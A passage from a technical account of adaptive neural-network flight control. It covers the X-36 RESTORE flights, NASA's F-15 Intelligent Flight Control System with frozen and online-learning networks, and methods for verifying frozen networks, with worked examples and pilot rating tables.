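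The network's independence from fault diagnosis has limits, because commands still have to be divided among the control surfaces. Several surfaces on a fighter can produce the same motion, and if one jams, a controller that hasn't detected the fault will keep sending it commands. Calise and Rysdyk accept that the aircraft needs to identify the fault to divide the commands well, but they argue that identification can be slow because the network keeps the aircraft stable in the meantime. The network cannot compensate when the remaining surfaces can't produce enough force to do what the pilot wants.

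### Lagging actuators and surfaces at their limits

The derivation assumed that the surface moves to δ at once, so the equations for the tracking error leave out the lag of real actuators. In a simulation of a simple pitch model, Calise and Rysdyk found that the original learning rule became unstable when the actuator had a time constant of 0.03 seconds. A modified rule, which accounts for unmodelled dynamics at the input, stayed stable with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The modification applied only to networks that are weighted sums of fixed basis functions.

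The same group had also developed a learning rule for networks with an inner layer of adjustable weights, which can match more complicated errors. In a missile simulation, a controller with such a network followed a command to turn the nose 90 degrees from the airflow better than a gain-scheduled controller did, even though the gain schedule used all the aerodynamic data and the network's controller started with data for only one flight condition. Calise and Rysdyk had no rule for this type of network that also handled actuator lag, and they warned that simply combining their separate solutions to the two problems might be too conservative to be useful.

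Control surfaces also have limited travel. If the weakened elevator in the example could move only 0.75 degrees, the aircraft would reach an acceleration of 3 at most. The tracking error would persist, and the rule would keep lowering the weight even though no weight could help. When the pilot relaxed the command, the network would be badly wrong. After the X-36 flights, Calise reported a remedy called pseudo-control hedging in *Research in Neural Network Based Adaptive Control*. It keeps the effects of limits and other known actuator behaviour out of the error that the network learns from. Calise regarded it as a major step towards certifying adaptive controllers for flight.

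The demonstration was a simulated climb of the X-33, a rocket plane that NASA was planning. Sixty seconds after launch, half of the aerodynamic surfaces swung to their limits in the direction that rolls the vehicle left. The remaining surfaces were too weak to hold it, and it rolled over three times before the air thinned enough for the controller to stop the motion. The network's output matched the inversion error throughout, and the vehicle recovered without any measurement of what had failed. The simulation shows that the network can keep learning correctly while the surfaces are at their limits, but three uncommanded rolls would be unacceptable to a crew.

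Calise and Rysdyk used simulations to test how widely they could use one rough model of the tiltrotor, taken from flight at 30 knots in helicopter mode. With the network running, the simulated aircraft followed pitch commands better than with its existing gain-scheduled system, and its response was about the same at other conditions, including aeroplane mode at 35,000 feet. No human pilot flew these comparisons. A mathematical pilot model worked the controls in the simulated landing approaches.

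### RESTORE and the X-36

Designers of stealthy fighters wanted to remove the tail. Writing from the point of view of a Boeing test pilot, Walker says in *Flight Testing the X-36* that this reduces structural weight, drag and cost but requires a complicated control system and unusual control surfaces. An aircraft without a fin tends to swing around backwards in flight, and the computer has to prevent that continuously. Damage to a control surface is therefore more urgent on a tailless aircraft than on a conventional one.

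The Air Force Research Laboratory paid for work on this problem under a programme called RESTORE, short for Reconfigurable Control for Tailless Fighter Aircraft. Lockheed Martin held one contract, according to FlightGlobal, and developed control software for its own design of tailless fighter. Boeing held another. Wise, Brinker and colleagues (1999), in *Direct adaptive reconfigurable flight control for a tailless advanced fighter aircraft*, a paper whose authors include Calise, describe the Boeing control law. It combined three parts:

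- The inversion and an online-learning network made the aircraft follow a reference model, as in the equations above.
- A control allocator divided the required pitching, rolling and yawing effort among the surfaces. It gave priority to the most critical axes and, where possible, reduced the loads on the airframe.
- An identification module estimated in flight how stable the aircraft was and how much effect each surface had. The allocator used these estimates, and so did the software that limited the commands.

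This arrangement follows Calise and Rysdyk's proposal, in which the network needs no diagnosis and a separate estimator helps distribute the work. Wise and colleagues compared the whole control law with plain dynamic inversion under unknown failures or damage.

For the flights, Boeing used the X-36, which it and NASA had already built and tested together. NASA's *X-36 Tailless Fighter Agility Research Aircraft* (2002) describes it as a 28 per cent scale version of a theoretical fighter, 19 feet long and weighing about 1,250 pounds with full fuel. It had small foreplanes ahead of the wing, ailerons that split open to act as brakes on one side, and an engine nozzle that could turn the jet to steer. It was unstable in both pitch and yaw. A pilot flew it from a ground station, using video from a nose camera and sound from an onboard microphone. Its flight control system had a single channel,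 without the backups of a crewed fly-by-wire aircraft.

NASA and Boeing split the cost of about $21 million for two aircraft and their testing, though only one flew. In 1997 it made 31 flights in 25 weeks, totalling 15 hours and 38 minutes, with four versions of conventional control software. It reached 206 knots and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of up to 40 degrees. The engineers therefore had a well-understood aircraft and control laws they trusted before they added software that learned.

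The Air Force laboratory then contracted Boeing to fly the RESTORE software. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *NASA/Boeing X-36* confirms that the aircraft flown in 1997, now in its collection, also made the two RESTORE flights in December 1998. The adaptive software ran together with the original control laws. During the flights, the team simulated several control surface failures. By NASA's account, the software compensated correctly each time, and the pilot could continue to fly the degraded aircraft safely.

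NASA concluded that the flights proved the approach viable. Its account lists successes but gives no Cooper-Harper ratings and no measurements of how closely the aircraft followed the reference model after each failure. It also doesn't describe how the aircraft would have flown with the same failures and no adaptation, so a reader cannot separate the network's contribution from that of the fixed gains. In the elevator example, the fixed gains alone restored the acceleration and left only a lag.

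### How far two flights can go

The flights did settle some questions that a simulation could not, because a simulation depends on its designers' assumptions about the aerodynamics, the actuators and the noise. The learning rule ran in real time with real sensors on an unstable aircraft, which would have departed from controlled flight within moments if the control system had stopped working. The X-36 was therefore a harder test than a stable aircraft would have been.

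The small number of injected failures limits any wider conclusion. Even if the team had injected ten failures, drawn at random from everything that could go wrong, a controller that fails in a quarter of all cases would still cope with all ten about once in 18 attempts. The failures actually injected were also not random, because engineers choose test cases that they expect the aircraft to survive.

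A simulated failure is also milder than real damage. Software can hold a control surface still or reduce its movement, then restore it a moment later, while the wing stays intact, the airflow undisturbed and the sensors working. The network in Calise's scheme is supposed to compensate for changes in the aircraft's own stability as well as the loss of a surface's effect, but control surface failures mainly test whether it can handle the loss of effect.

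The most serious difficulty for certification is that the results do not carry over to later flights, whereas those of a gain schedule would. The network's weights at any moment depend on the commands, gusts and failures up to then, so two flights cover only two paths through the learned state space, the set of all weights the controller could reach.

Six months after the flights, Boeing engineers Wise, Sedwick and Ikeda (1999) wrote in *Nonlinear Control Of Fighter Aircraft* that engineers would need tools to assess stability margins before they could move reconfigurable controls into production aircraft. The usual analysis treats the aircraft as fixed at one steady condition, which leaves out the changes in the controller. They developed a method that describes the system as a gain schedule with varying parameters and searches for a mathematical guarantee that it stays stable as those parameters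 vary. They applied it to a simulated tailless fighter with battle damage. The method suits a controller that moves between known settings, but it is harder to apply to a network whose weights depend on the history of the flight.

Hovakimyan, who worked with Calise on the theory and later developed a rival method, calls RESTORE and the later guided-bomb work a landmark, but lists several lessons. The controllers could handle only uncertainties that changed slowly, and engineers could not predict how the aircraft would behave while the network was still learning. Faster adaptation produced rapid oscillations in the commands to the control surfaces and reduced the delay the control loop could tolerate. To find the best adaptation rate, engineers ran many simulations with randomly varied conditions, which was expensive. Boeing asked the researchers how fast a controller could adapt and still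 be robust.

Hovakimyan also credits the programmes with showing that designers could do without wind-tunnel tests to measure aerodynamic coefficients. Boeing estimated that these tests cost $8 million to $10 million. The X-36 alone is weak evidence for that claim, because NASA and Boeing tested its design extensively in wind tunnels before they built it. A controller that needs little of this data is still valuable, but a manufacturer saves the money only by skipping the tests, and an uncrewed weapon is a better place to try that.

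## Networks frozen before flight and networks that learn in flight

The network on the X-36 changed its weights throughout each flight. Engineers can instead use a pre-trained, or frozen, network, which they train on the ground before fixing its weights and loading the same copy into every aircraft. In the patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, which uses aircraft fuel gauges as its example, Zakrzewski argues that neural networks have a reputation for unpredictability mainly because people confuse training with use. Training can be unpredictable, but once it ends, the network is an ordinary mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same inputs.

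Suppose a network estimates how strongly one degree of tail movement pitches the aircraft at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. If the weights are frozen, an engineer can calculate the estimate before delivery, and it will never change. If the weights change in flight, the engineer can calculate the estimate only for a particular set of weights, without knowing which set the aircraft will have. Regulators still rely on this distinction. The first generation of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System for the F-15 included both kinds of network.

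### A wind-tunnel table in the form of a network

The test aircraft, NASA 837, was a preproduction F-15B that had earlier flown as the F-15 ACTIVE. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes it as heavily modified. It had small foreplanes made from F/A-18 tail surfaces, engine nozzles that could redirect the exhaust, and a four-channel fly-by-wire system.

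The controller needed the aircraft's stability and control derivatives for the *A* and *B* terms of the dynamic inversion equations. A stability derivative gives the change in a force or turning moment when the aircraft's motion changes, such as the extra pitching moment for each degree of angle of attack. A control derivative gives the change for each degree that a control surface moves. Engineers measure these derivatives in wind tunnels and usually store them in large tables.

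A frozen network replaced the tables on the F-15. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a guide by Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), gives its specification. The network had to produce 44 values about 40 times a second from eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, two angles to the airflow and four surface positions. It had to fit in less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory. The error in any derivative could not exceed 15 per cent of its range, and the average error had to stay below 5 per cent.

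Engineers checked the network at points left out of its training data. In the guide's sample data, the training set has sideslip angles (how far the nose points to one side of the oncoming air) of 0, 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees, and the test set has 1, 3.5 and 6.25. The software also clipped inputs to the range of the training data, so the network received Mach 1.6 for any higher speed. That range did not include the landing configuration.

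### Gains from a Riccati equation

Boeing's controller calculated its own gains from the derivatives using a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator. The software solves a Riccati equation to find the gains that minimise the sum, over time, of a penalty for error and a penalty for moving the control surfaces.

With a single variable, the equation is short enough to solve by hand. Let *x* be the error in pitch rate and *u* the elevator movement, and suppose that *x*′ = *ax* + *bu*. Here *a* is the rate at which an error grows if nobody corrects it, and *b* is the effect of the elevator. If the penalties are *x*² and *u*², the Riccati equation is

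2*ap* − *b*²*p*² + 1 = 0

and the best gain is *k* = *bp*, with *u* = −*kx*. Take *b* = 2. If errors neither grow nor shrink on their own, *a* is 0, *p* is 0.5 and the gain is 1. If the aircraft is unstable and *a* is 1.5, *p* is 1 and the gain is 2. Errors then shrink at a rate of *bk* − *a*, or 2.5 per second. If wrong derivatives led the controller to use a gain of 1 on the unstable aircraft, errors would shrink at only 0.5 per second. The aircraft would still be stable, but it would respond loosely.

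According to Mackall and colleagues, the F-15's controller solved a larger version of this equation ten times a second. Its gains therefore changed in flight, but no part of it learned. The same flight condition, surface positions and pilot settings produced the same gains, much as in a gain schedule.

### The 1999 flights and a mistake in the training data

Tech Briefs describes two stages in the 1999 tests. At first the frozen network ran on live flight data, and only the recording instruments received its output. Then it supplied derivatives to the controller, which flew the aircraft, while the pilot could switch back quickly to the conventional control laws. NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) reports a total of 15 flights in a small part of the aircraft's range of speeds and altitudes, from about Mach 0.6 to 0.9 at 15,000 feet and from about Mach 0.85 to 1.4 at 35,000 feet.

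Tech Briefs lists Level 1 handling among the results, while Williams-Hayes reports degraded handling in pitch. The aircraft may have earned Level 1 in some conditions, but Williams-Hayes's later account is more convincing on pitch because it gives the cause. The engineers had trained the network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones, and nobody realised this until the flights were over.

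Checking the network against its training data could not have revealed the mistake, because a network that matched the square-nozzle data perfectly would have met its specification and still described a different aircraft. A lookup table built from the same data would have had the same fault. The specification offered some protection because it required engineers to double and to halve three of the main derivatives and show that the aircraft still had acceptable handling and margins.

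When NASA restarted the programme in 2001, the team left the mistake in place to see whether the learning part of the system could find it. The frozen network and its controller flew again in 2002. NASA planned ten flights over about six weeks to calibrate new instruments, repeat some of the 1999 test points and collect data for ground tests of the next piece of software.

### Measuring the aircraft and storing the difference

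The next piece was parameter identification, which estimates the derivatives from the aircraft's motion in flight. It is hard to separate the effects of surfaces that move together. Suppose the stabilator, the F-15's all-moving tail, always moves 2 degrees when the foreplane moves 1, and the aircraft responds with a pitching moment of 10 units. The stabilator might contribute 5 units per degree and the foreplane nothing, or the stabilator 4 and the foreplane 2. Any amount of such data would fit both possibilities equally well.

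The pilot's inputs produced this kind of overlap on the F-15. The first version of the algorithm estimated 26 derivatives. Williams-Hayes reports that the team cut the number to 13 by dropping those for the ailerons, the foreplanes and the aircraft's rates of rotation. The system kept the frozen values for these, including any errors in them. The software also tested each estimate for its statistical uncertainty, the information in the data and its persistence over time, then marked it valid or invalid. Tech Briefs describes this automatic checking as a secondary goal of the flight work, needed to determine which data the learning network should use.

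The learning network, a dynamic cell structure, received the differences between the valid estimates and the frozen values. This type of network works like a map that updates itself, with each node representing a region of flight conditions. As Mackall and colleagues describe it, the network finds the node closest to the current condition and outputs the values stored there. On the F-15, the output was a set of corrections to the 26 derivatives.

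To learn, the network moves the closest node and its neighbours part of the way towards the new data. With a learning rate of 0.1, a node at Mach 0.70 that receives data from Mach 0.80 moves to Mach 0.71. The network also strengthens links between nodes that respond together, lets unused links fade, and can add nodes. NASA chose this design partly for its long-term memory. When the aircraft returned to a speed and altitude, the network could reuse the corrections it had learned there.

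The same memory makes the network hard to verify, because the number of nodes and their positions depend on where the aircraft has flown. Mackall and colleagues advise testers to examine the whole boundary between regions, where the network can pick the wrong node, but the boundaries move as the network learns. Their guide deals mainly with the frozen network and leaves the problems specific to learning networks to research then under way.

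### What the 2003 flights measured

All the parts flew together in the summer of 2003, but the learning network had no effect on the controls. The aircraft recorded the network's corrections and transmitted them to the ground, while the controller kept using the frozen values. In 2002 NASA had expected these flights to show the system adapting to simulated failures, which it could not do without a connection to the controls. In the announcement SpaceNews published, project manager John Carter nevertheless called the work a significant step towards "learning, thinking, aircraft".

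The flights did test whether the software could measure how the aircraft responded to its control surfaces. In one 15-second automatic manoeuvre, at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, the surfaces moved at different frequencies so that the algorithm could separate their effects. The first valid estimate of the stabilator's effect on pitch came after about four seconds. Until then, the learning network's total was identical to the frozen value. Afterwards, it followed the estimates with some smoothing.

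Two such manoeuvres gave nearly the same corrections to the two pitching-moment derivatives (0.0025 and 0.0024 for one, 0.0014 and 0.0013 for the other). The corrections to the two vertical-force derivatives differed by nearly a factor of two between manoeuvres. The main finding was that the correction to the change in pitching moment with angle of attack was more than half the size of the frozen value. An error in this derivative is consistent with the nozzle mistake, which the team expected to affect pitching moment most.

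Williams-Hayes then put the corrections into a simulator. The simulated aircraft matched the flight data more closely, its predicted pitch handling improved from Level 2 to Level 1, and its predicted average Cooper-Harper rating improved by more than 2 points. These ratings were calculated from the simulated response, and no pilot flew the aircraft with the corrections switched on. The 2003 flights are therefore good evidence that the system could find an error in its model, but weaker evidence that the corrections would have made the aircraft fly better. A second generation of the system, with a learning network like Calise's, later acted on the controls.

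### Bounding a frozen network between its test points

Zakrzewski worked for Goodrich, an aircraft equipment maker that wanted a neural network to calculate how much fuel is in a tank. The calculation is awkward because tanks have irregular shapes and the fuel surface tilts as the aircraft manoeuvres. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the usual solution, a lookup table generated from a detailed computer model of the tank. Such tables grow quickly, and one with five inputs and 20 stored values of each has 3.2 million entries. A network with five inputs and 20 neurons in one inner layer has 141 weights.

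The table does have an advantage for a certifier, who can find its limits by reading it. When the software blends neighbouring entries, the result always lies between the smallest and largest of them. Reading a network's weights does not reveal its limits in the same way, and a network that passes tests at many points may still misbehave between them.

*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) bounded the error between test points by limiting how fast it can grow. This limit, called a Lipschitz constant, comes from the weights. For example, a small network might have the height of the fuel in centimetres as its only input, the fuel mass in kilograms as its output, and two inner neurons with input weights of 0.06 and 0.08 and output weights of 20 and 10. The curve inside each neuron never rises faster than 1, so the output cannot change by more than 0.06 × 20 +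 0.08 × 10 = 2 kilograms per centimetre. If the trusted table also changes by at most 2, the error, which is the difference between the two, changes by at most 4 kilograms per centimetre.

Now test the network against the table at five heights:

| Fuel height (cm) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network minus table (kg) | +1 | −2 | +3 | +1 | 0 |

The error is 3 kilograms at a height of 20 centimetres and 1 kilogram at 30, and between them it can change by at most 4 kilograms per centimetre. The largest possible error is therefore 22 kilograms, reached if the error rises at that rate for 4.75 centimetres and then falls at the same rate. The general rule gives the same answer by adding the average of the two measured errors, 2, to the growth limit times half the spacing, 4 × 5 = 20. Calculating the upper and lower limits for every interval in this way shows that the error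 always lies between −20.5 and +22 kilograms.

If the gauge has to be accurate to 5 kilograms, this result is too loose to establish that, even if the network is good. Testing at every centimetre reduces the growth term from 20 kilograms to 2. If the measured errors at all 41 points are then within 3 kilograms, the error is within 5 kilograms at every height in the range, including untested heights. Zakrzewski also gives a tighter calculation that uses the slopes of both functions at the test points. Where the network and the table rise at nearly the same rate, their difference hardly changes from one point to the next.

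A working fuel gauge has to infer the amount of fuel from several noisy sensors, such as pressure gauges and ultrasonic probes. Zakrzewski's *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (2002) extended the method to that case. In the small example, a height sensor that is wrong by at most half a centimetre would add at most 1 kilogram to the error. The guarantee still depends on the computer model of the tank and sensors. If the model is wrong, the network will be wrong too, as happened with the F-15's square nozzles. Zakrzewski accepts that the authority may have to certify the model as well.

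Computing time is the other limit. With 41 test values per input, five inputs need 116 million test points, which a computer checking a million a second finishes in about two minutes. Eight inputs need about 8 trillion, which would take the same computer three months. The F-15's designers had split their frozen network into smaller ones with three to five inputs each, which would have kept such a check practical.

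For larger problems, Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, proposed testing randomly chosen inputs, because the number of samples needed does not depend on how many inputs the network has. If 4.6 billion random samples produce no failure, an engineer can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion. A computer can evaluate a small frozen network that many times. However, the failure rate applies only to the chosen mix of inputs, and random testing, unlike the grid method, cannot rule out a rare bad input.

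Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, adapted the bounds to networks built from polynomials and intended for flight control. They reported that the FAA was qualifying a software tool based on the method.

### What freezing solves and what it costs

Zakrzewski concludes that if an authority can certify a lookup table, it should be able to certify a frozen network that does the same job. Wilkinson and colleagues largely agree. They think a network with fixed weights raises much the same concerns in service as a conventional design, provided reviewers have thoroughly examined its nonlinear behaviour. But the training data must contain everything the network is supposed to do, and because nobody can trace an individual weight back to a requirement, the evidence has to come from the network's behaviour. The grid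 method supplies that evidence for small networks.

In flight control, freezing a network gives up most of what the designers wanted. NASA's case for the F-15 project was that a major failure makes a predefined control system "virtually worthless", and a frozen network is part of the predefined system. If the F-15 had lost half its stabilator, the frozen network would have kept supplying the derivatives of an intact aircraft, and the gains computed from the Riccati equation would have suited that aircraft instead of the damaged one. A frozen network can still replace a lookup table with something smaller and perhaps more accurate, since Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a network can exploit relationships between sensors that a table treats as independent.

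How much this matters depends on the job. Goodrich wanted a compact function for a tank whose shape does not change, so it lost almost nothing by freezing the network. Damage is a strong argument for learning in flight, because it happens after the last opportunity to retrain. The nozzle mistake is a weaker argument, because the engineers could have retrained the network on the right data before the next series of flights.

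One compromise would be to let a network learn in flight, freeze it after landing and run the grid test before the next take-off. This could work for slow changes such as wear, though every aircraft would then have its own network to verify. It could not help a pilot whose aircraft has just lost a control surface, because the network has to adapt during that flight. The F-15's corrections began to change within about four seconds of such a failure. The error bound also requires a trusted function to compare the network with, and nobody has one for an aircraft with unforeseen damage.

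## The F-15 and F/A-18 flights with simulated failures

The learning network that flew on NASA's F-15 in 2003 was not connected to the controls. In early 2006 NASA began flights with a second-generation system, in which an online-learning network based on the design by Calise's group helped fly the aircraft while software simulated a failure. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, reports that the network had to improve the aircraft by one handling-quality level during a simulated failure. An aircraft rated 5 with the failure, for example, would have to reach 3½ or better once the network was on.

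### Three small networks with limits on what they could learn

The F-15's four-channel flight computers ran a baseline controller with a reference model, dynamic inversion and fixed gains on the error. It also had integrators, which add up the error over time and keep moving the surfaces until the error disappears, so they can retrim an aircraft with a jammed surface without any learning.

The networks ran on a separate computer that had no backup. Because a fault there could have produced a sudden, violent command, a limiter in the flight computers checked the networks' output and could switch the research system off. The team had planned to include supersonic flight but dropped it because of design difficulties and a shortage of resources. That left a flight envelope of 15,000 to 35,000 feet and 275 knots to Mach 0.95. The pilots rated the aircraft's handling at only one point in that envelope,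 Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet.

The roll network had 6 inputs, the pitch network 7 and the yaw network 10, with one weight for each input. NASA had dropped the products of inputs that the tiltrotor's network used, so that engineers could analyse the effect of each input separately. The pitch inputs were the pitch command, the pitch-rate error, the accumulated error, the angle of attack, a constant, and the commands for roll and yaw. The last two let the pitch network cancel a pitching motion that began whenever the pilot rolled.

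Two restrictions limited how much the networks could learn. Each weight had a maximum size, and each input had a dead zone, a range of small errors that the learning rule ignored. To set the dead zones, the engineers simulated moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a healthy aircraft and used 120 per cent of the errors they saw. For example, if the error in such a manoeuvre reached 5 units, the weight would not change until the error passed 6.

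### The two failures and the two tasks

The first failure made the aircraft less stable. The F-15's foreplanes destabilise it if they stay still, so the flight computers normally move them as the angle of attack changes. The team multiplied that movement by a number less than 1. At 0 the foreplanes stayed still, and at −0.5, the most severe setting in the first flights, they moved half the normal distance in the opposite direction.

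The second failure locked the left stabilator, one half of the all-moving tail, at its steady-flight (trim) position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. At 4 degrees, the right stabilator had to move 3 degrees further to hold the nose level, and the ailerons had to move more than 5 degrees each to stop the aircraft rolling. The pilot then had only half the usual pitch control, and each pitch command also rolled the aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that pulling the stick produced more roll than pitch.

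Two NASA pilots flew two tasks. In the first, they held formation beside an F/A-18, moved out of position on purpose and then corrected. In the second, they followed an F/A-18 through a 3g turn and held the gunsight on it. Good performance meant staying within 5 thousandths of a radian of the aiming point 75 per cent of the time, which is 5 feet at a distance of 1,000 feet. The pilots gave separate ratings for getting into position (gross acquisition) and staying there (fine tracking). They flew each task with no failure, with the failure alone, and with both the failure and the network. They sometimes rocked the nose up and down beforehand to train the network.

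### Ratings with the network off and on

The table gives fine-tracking ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale and ratings on the six-point oscillation scale. The first number in each pair is for the failure with the network off, and the second is with it on. Where pilot B rated pitch and roll separately, the table shows both. A dash means Bomben and colleagues list no rating.

| Failure | Task | Pilot A, tracking | Pilot A, oscillation | Pilot B, tracking | Pilot B, oscillation |
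|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreplanes at −0.5 | Formation | 3 to 2 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 2 | 3 to 1 |
| Stabilator locked at trim | Formation | 3 to 3 | 3 to 4, then 3 | 4 to 4 (pitch), 7 (roll) | 4 to 2 (pitch), 4 (roll) |
| Stabilator locked at −2° | Formation | 3 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 4 (pitch), 7 (roll) | 2 to 2 (pitch), 5 (roll) |
| Stabilator locked at −4° | Formation | 3 to 3 | 2 to 2 | 3 to 4 (pitch), 4 (roll) | 2 to 2 (pitch), 2 (roll) |
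| Stabilator locked at trim | 3g turn | 4 to 4 | 2 to 3 | pitch 4 to 3–5, roll 5 to 4.5 | pitch 2 to 5, roll 2 to 1 |
| Stabilator locked at −2° | 3g turn | – | – | pitch 2.5 to 6, roll 3 to 6 | pitch 2 to 4, roll 2 to 2 |
| Stabilator locked at −4° | 3g turn | 4 to 5 | 4 to 4 | – | – |

The network came closest to its goal with the foreplane failure. Pilot B's tracking rating in formation improved by a full level, from 4 to 2. In the 3g turn, pilot A's rating for getting the gunsight onto the target improved from 4 to 3, which also crosses the boundary between levels. But pilot B's rating for regaining position in formation worsened from 3 to 4, and in the turn pilot B found pitch slightly better and roll worse with the network.

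With the locked stabilator, fine tracking improved in one of the ten comparisons, stayed the same in three, got worse in five and was mixed in one. Two of pilot B's formation ratings for roll reached 7, which is Level 3. In the 3g turn with the stabilator locked at trim, pilot B's oscillation rating for pitch went from 2 to 5.

Gross acquisition in the turn went better. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 with the stabilator locked at trim, and from 5 to 4 with it at −4 degrees. Training the network beforehand improved the −4 degree rating to 3, but worsened pilot A's rating from 3 to 5 with the stabilator at −2 degrees.

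The network met the target in some tasks but not for the failures in general, and in several tasks it worsened the aircraft's handling by a level. In many cases it could not improve the rating, because pilots already rated the aircraft with the failure as Level 1, the best level. The network did not harm the handling when there was no failure.

### How the network caused a roll oscillation

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced pilot B's roll problem to individual weights. They took the weights recorded at the end of each formation task, held them constant in a model of the aircraft and calculated how the aircraft would respond to the stick. In the two cases that pilot B had rated 7, unlike the others, the modelled aircraft no longer rolled like a normal aeroplane.

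The main cause of the abnormal roll response was the pitch network's weight on the roll command. This weight had grown to 0.33 and was reducing the pitching that rolling produced, as intended. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes set it to zero in the model, the roll response became normal, but the unwanted pitching returned. Increasing the size of the roll network's weight on the roll command worked better. That weight had reached only −0.15. At its limit of −0.5, the roll response was normal and they saw no drawback.

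The roll network had not reached this value because it had stopped learning. Formation flying is mostly a pitch task, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the roll oscillation. The pitch network kept adapting without a matching change in the roll network. The dead zones suited a healthy aircraft but were too large for this one, although smaller ones would have made the networks more sensitive to ordinary errors.

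Once the aircraft had retrimmed, it responded to small stick movements in nearly the same way in all three locked positions. But the same pilot doing the same task rated roll tracking 7, 7 and 4, because the networks had learned different weights each time. Testing only the −4 degree case would not have revealed the oscillation.

The network did help pilot A when the stabilator was at −2 degrees. The pilot said that the aircraft felt less sluggish, and the model likewise showed a quicker pitch response and about 30 per cent less unwanted roll when the pilot moved the stick fore and aft.

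### What the engineers learned in 2006

The baseline controller's integrators compensated reasonably well for the failures, so Bomben and colleagues found it difficult to determine the network's full contribution. The foreplane failure was also milder in flight than the simulator had predicted, so the network had less to correct.

An earlier baseline controller, tested in simulation, had hidden the network's effect even more, because its gain was so high that it handled the simulated failures almost alone. However, the high gain also fed too much of the airframe's vibration back to the control surfaces, which could have made the vibration grow. The team reduced the gain to obtain safe margins against this. The baseline controller then handled failures much less well, so the network had to do significantly more.

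The baseline controller caused some of the trouble. Its dynamic inversion calculates in advance how much yaw control to add for a clean roll, assuming the aircraft is intact. With one stabilator locked, this combination of roll and yaw control produced motions that the network could not remove. The aircraft flew acceptably with the failure only after the team replaced the yaw part of the inversion with a conventional controller.

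The pilots also adapted to the simulated failures. When pilot A first flew with the stabilator locked at trim, he or she gave ratings of 6 for acquisition and 5 for tracking and reported a strong tendency to oscillate. A flight control channel then failed, and the flight ended before the crew could try the network. On a later flight with the same failure and the network still off, pilot A rated both tasks 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which cancelled some of the roll. Bomben and colleagues compare the network's later ratings with those of the first flight and report a marked improvement from Level 2 to Level 1, but the pilot's practice had produced the same improvement without the network. They suggest using guest pilots who meet the severe failures without first practising on mild ones.

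Adaptation also took time, which the pilot of a damaged aircraft may not have. Pilot A noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds of formation flying with the stabilator locked at trim, and the weights had changed significantly by then.

The large amount of tuning the system needed to work across the flight region did the most to undermine the original idea. The team did much of this tuning by trial in the piloted simulator. Bomben and colleagues acknowledge that needing so much tuning contradicts the promise of handling an unforeseen failure. If engineers have to adjust the learning until it copes with a jammed stabilator, its success there is little evidence that it would cope with a missing wingtip.

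### A more severe loss of stability

NASA next made the simulated foreplane failure more severe. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports flights with the multiplier as low as −1.75 without the network and −1.5 with it. The pilots moved the stick back and forth steadily faster, and engineers calculated the stability margins from the recordings.

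An unstable aircraft needs some minimum gain to stay under control, so it has a gain margin on the low side as well as the high side. The table shows the phase margin and the percentage by which the gain in the stabilator loop could fall before the control system could no longer stabilize the aircraft. The percentages are converted from Bosworth's decibels.

| Foreplane multiplier | Allowed fall in gain, network off | Allowed fall in gain, network on | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on |
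|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown | 12° | not flown |

At −0.5, the setting the pilots had rated in 2006, the network hardly changed the margins. At −1.5, it raised the phase margin from 17 degrees to the 45 degrees that designers normally want. This improvement, measured rather than judged by a pilot, is the best evidence from the F-15 that the network could make a damaged aircraft safer. When Bosworth wrote, the pilots had not finished the formation and tracking tasks at these settings.

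The measurements have a weakness that matters for certification, because a margin describes a controller with constant gains and these weights kept changing. Bosworth fixed them at their average over the manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary, and checked that other choices gave reasonable agreement. When a pilot repeated the manoeuvre at −1.5, the weights moved further, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the higher gain reduced the margin on the high side and could eventually have excited the vibration that had led the team to lower the baseline's gain.

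The learning rule could not prevent this because it used only the tracking error. It did not measure the stability margin, so it would have responded to a shrinking margin only once the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth suggested including the margin in the learning rule, or letting the reference model change so that a damaged aircraft would not have to respond like a healthy one.

### The revised network

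The next version, generation 2a, addressed the roll oscillations. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues identify a flaw in the choice of inputs. One input to each of the pitch and roll networks included the correction that the fixed gains had calculated from the tracking error. The learning rule used that same error, so the input and the learning signal usually had the same sign. Their product was therefore usually positive, and the weight tended to grow in one direction even when the errors were small.

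A delay of 0.05 to 0.06 seconds between the networks' computer and the flight computers made this worse. The aircraft responded slightly late whenever the pilot moved the stick, and no weight could remove the resulting error. The weight grew anyway, which had the same effect as raising the gain. Eventually the aircraft would oscillate, which would produce more error and make the weight grow faster. The large dead zones and the weight limits had been a way to contain this growth.

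The team made five changes:

1. The networks received the reference model's acceleration without the fixed gains' correction.
2. A single dead zone for each axis replaced the separate ones for each input. In roll, the network ignored errors below 2 degrees per second.
3. The yaw network learned from the error in sideslip angle instead of from the rudder command.
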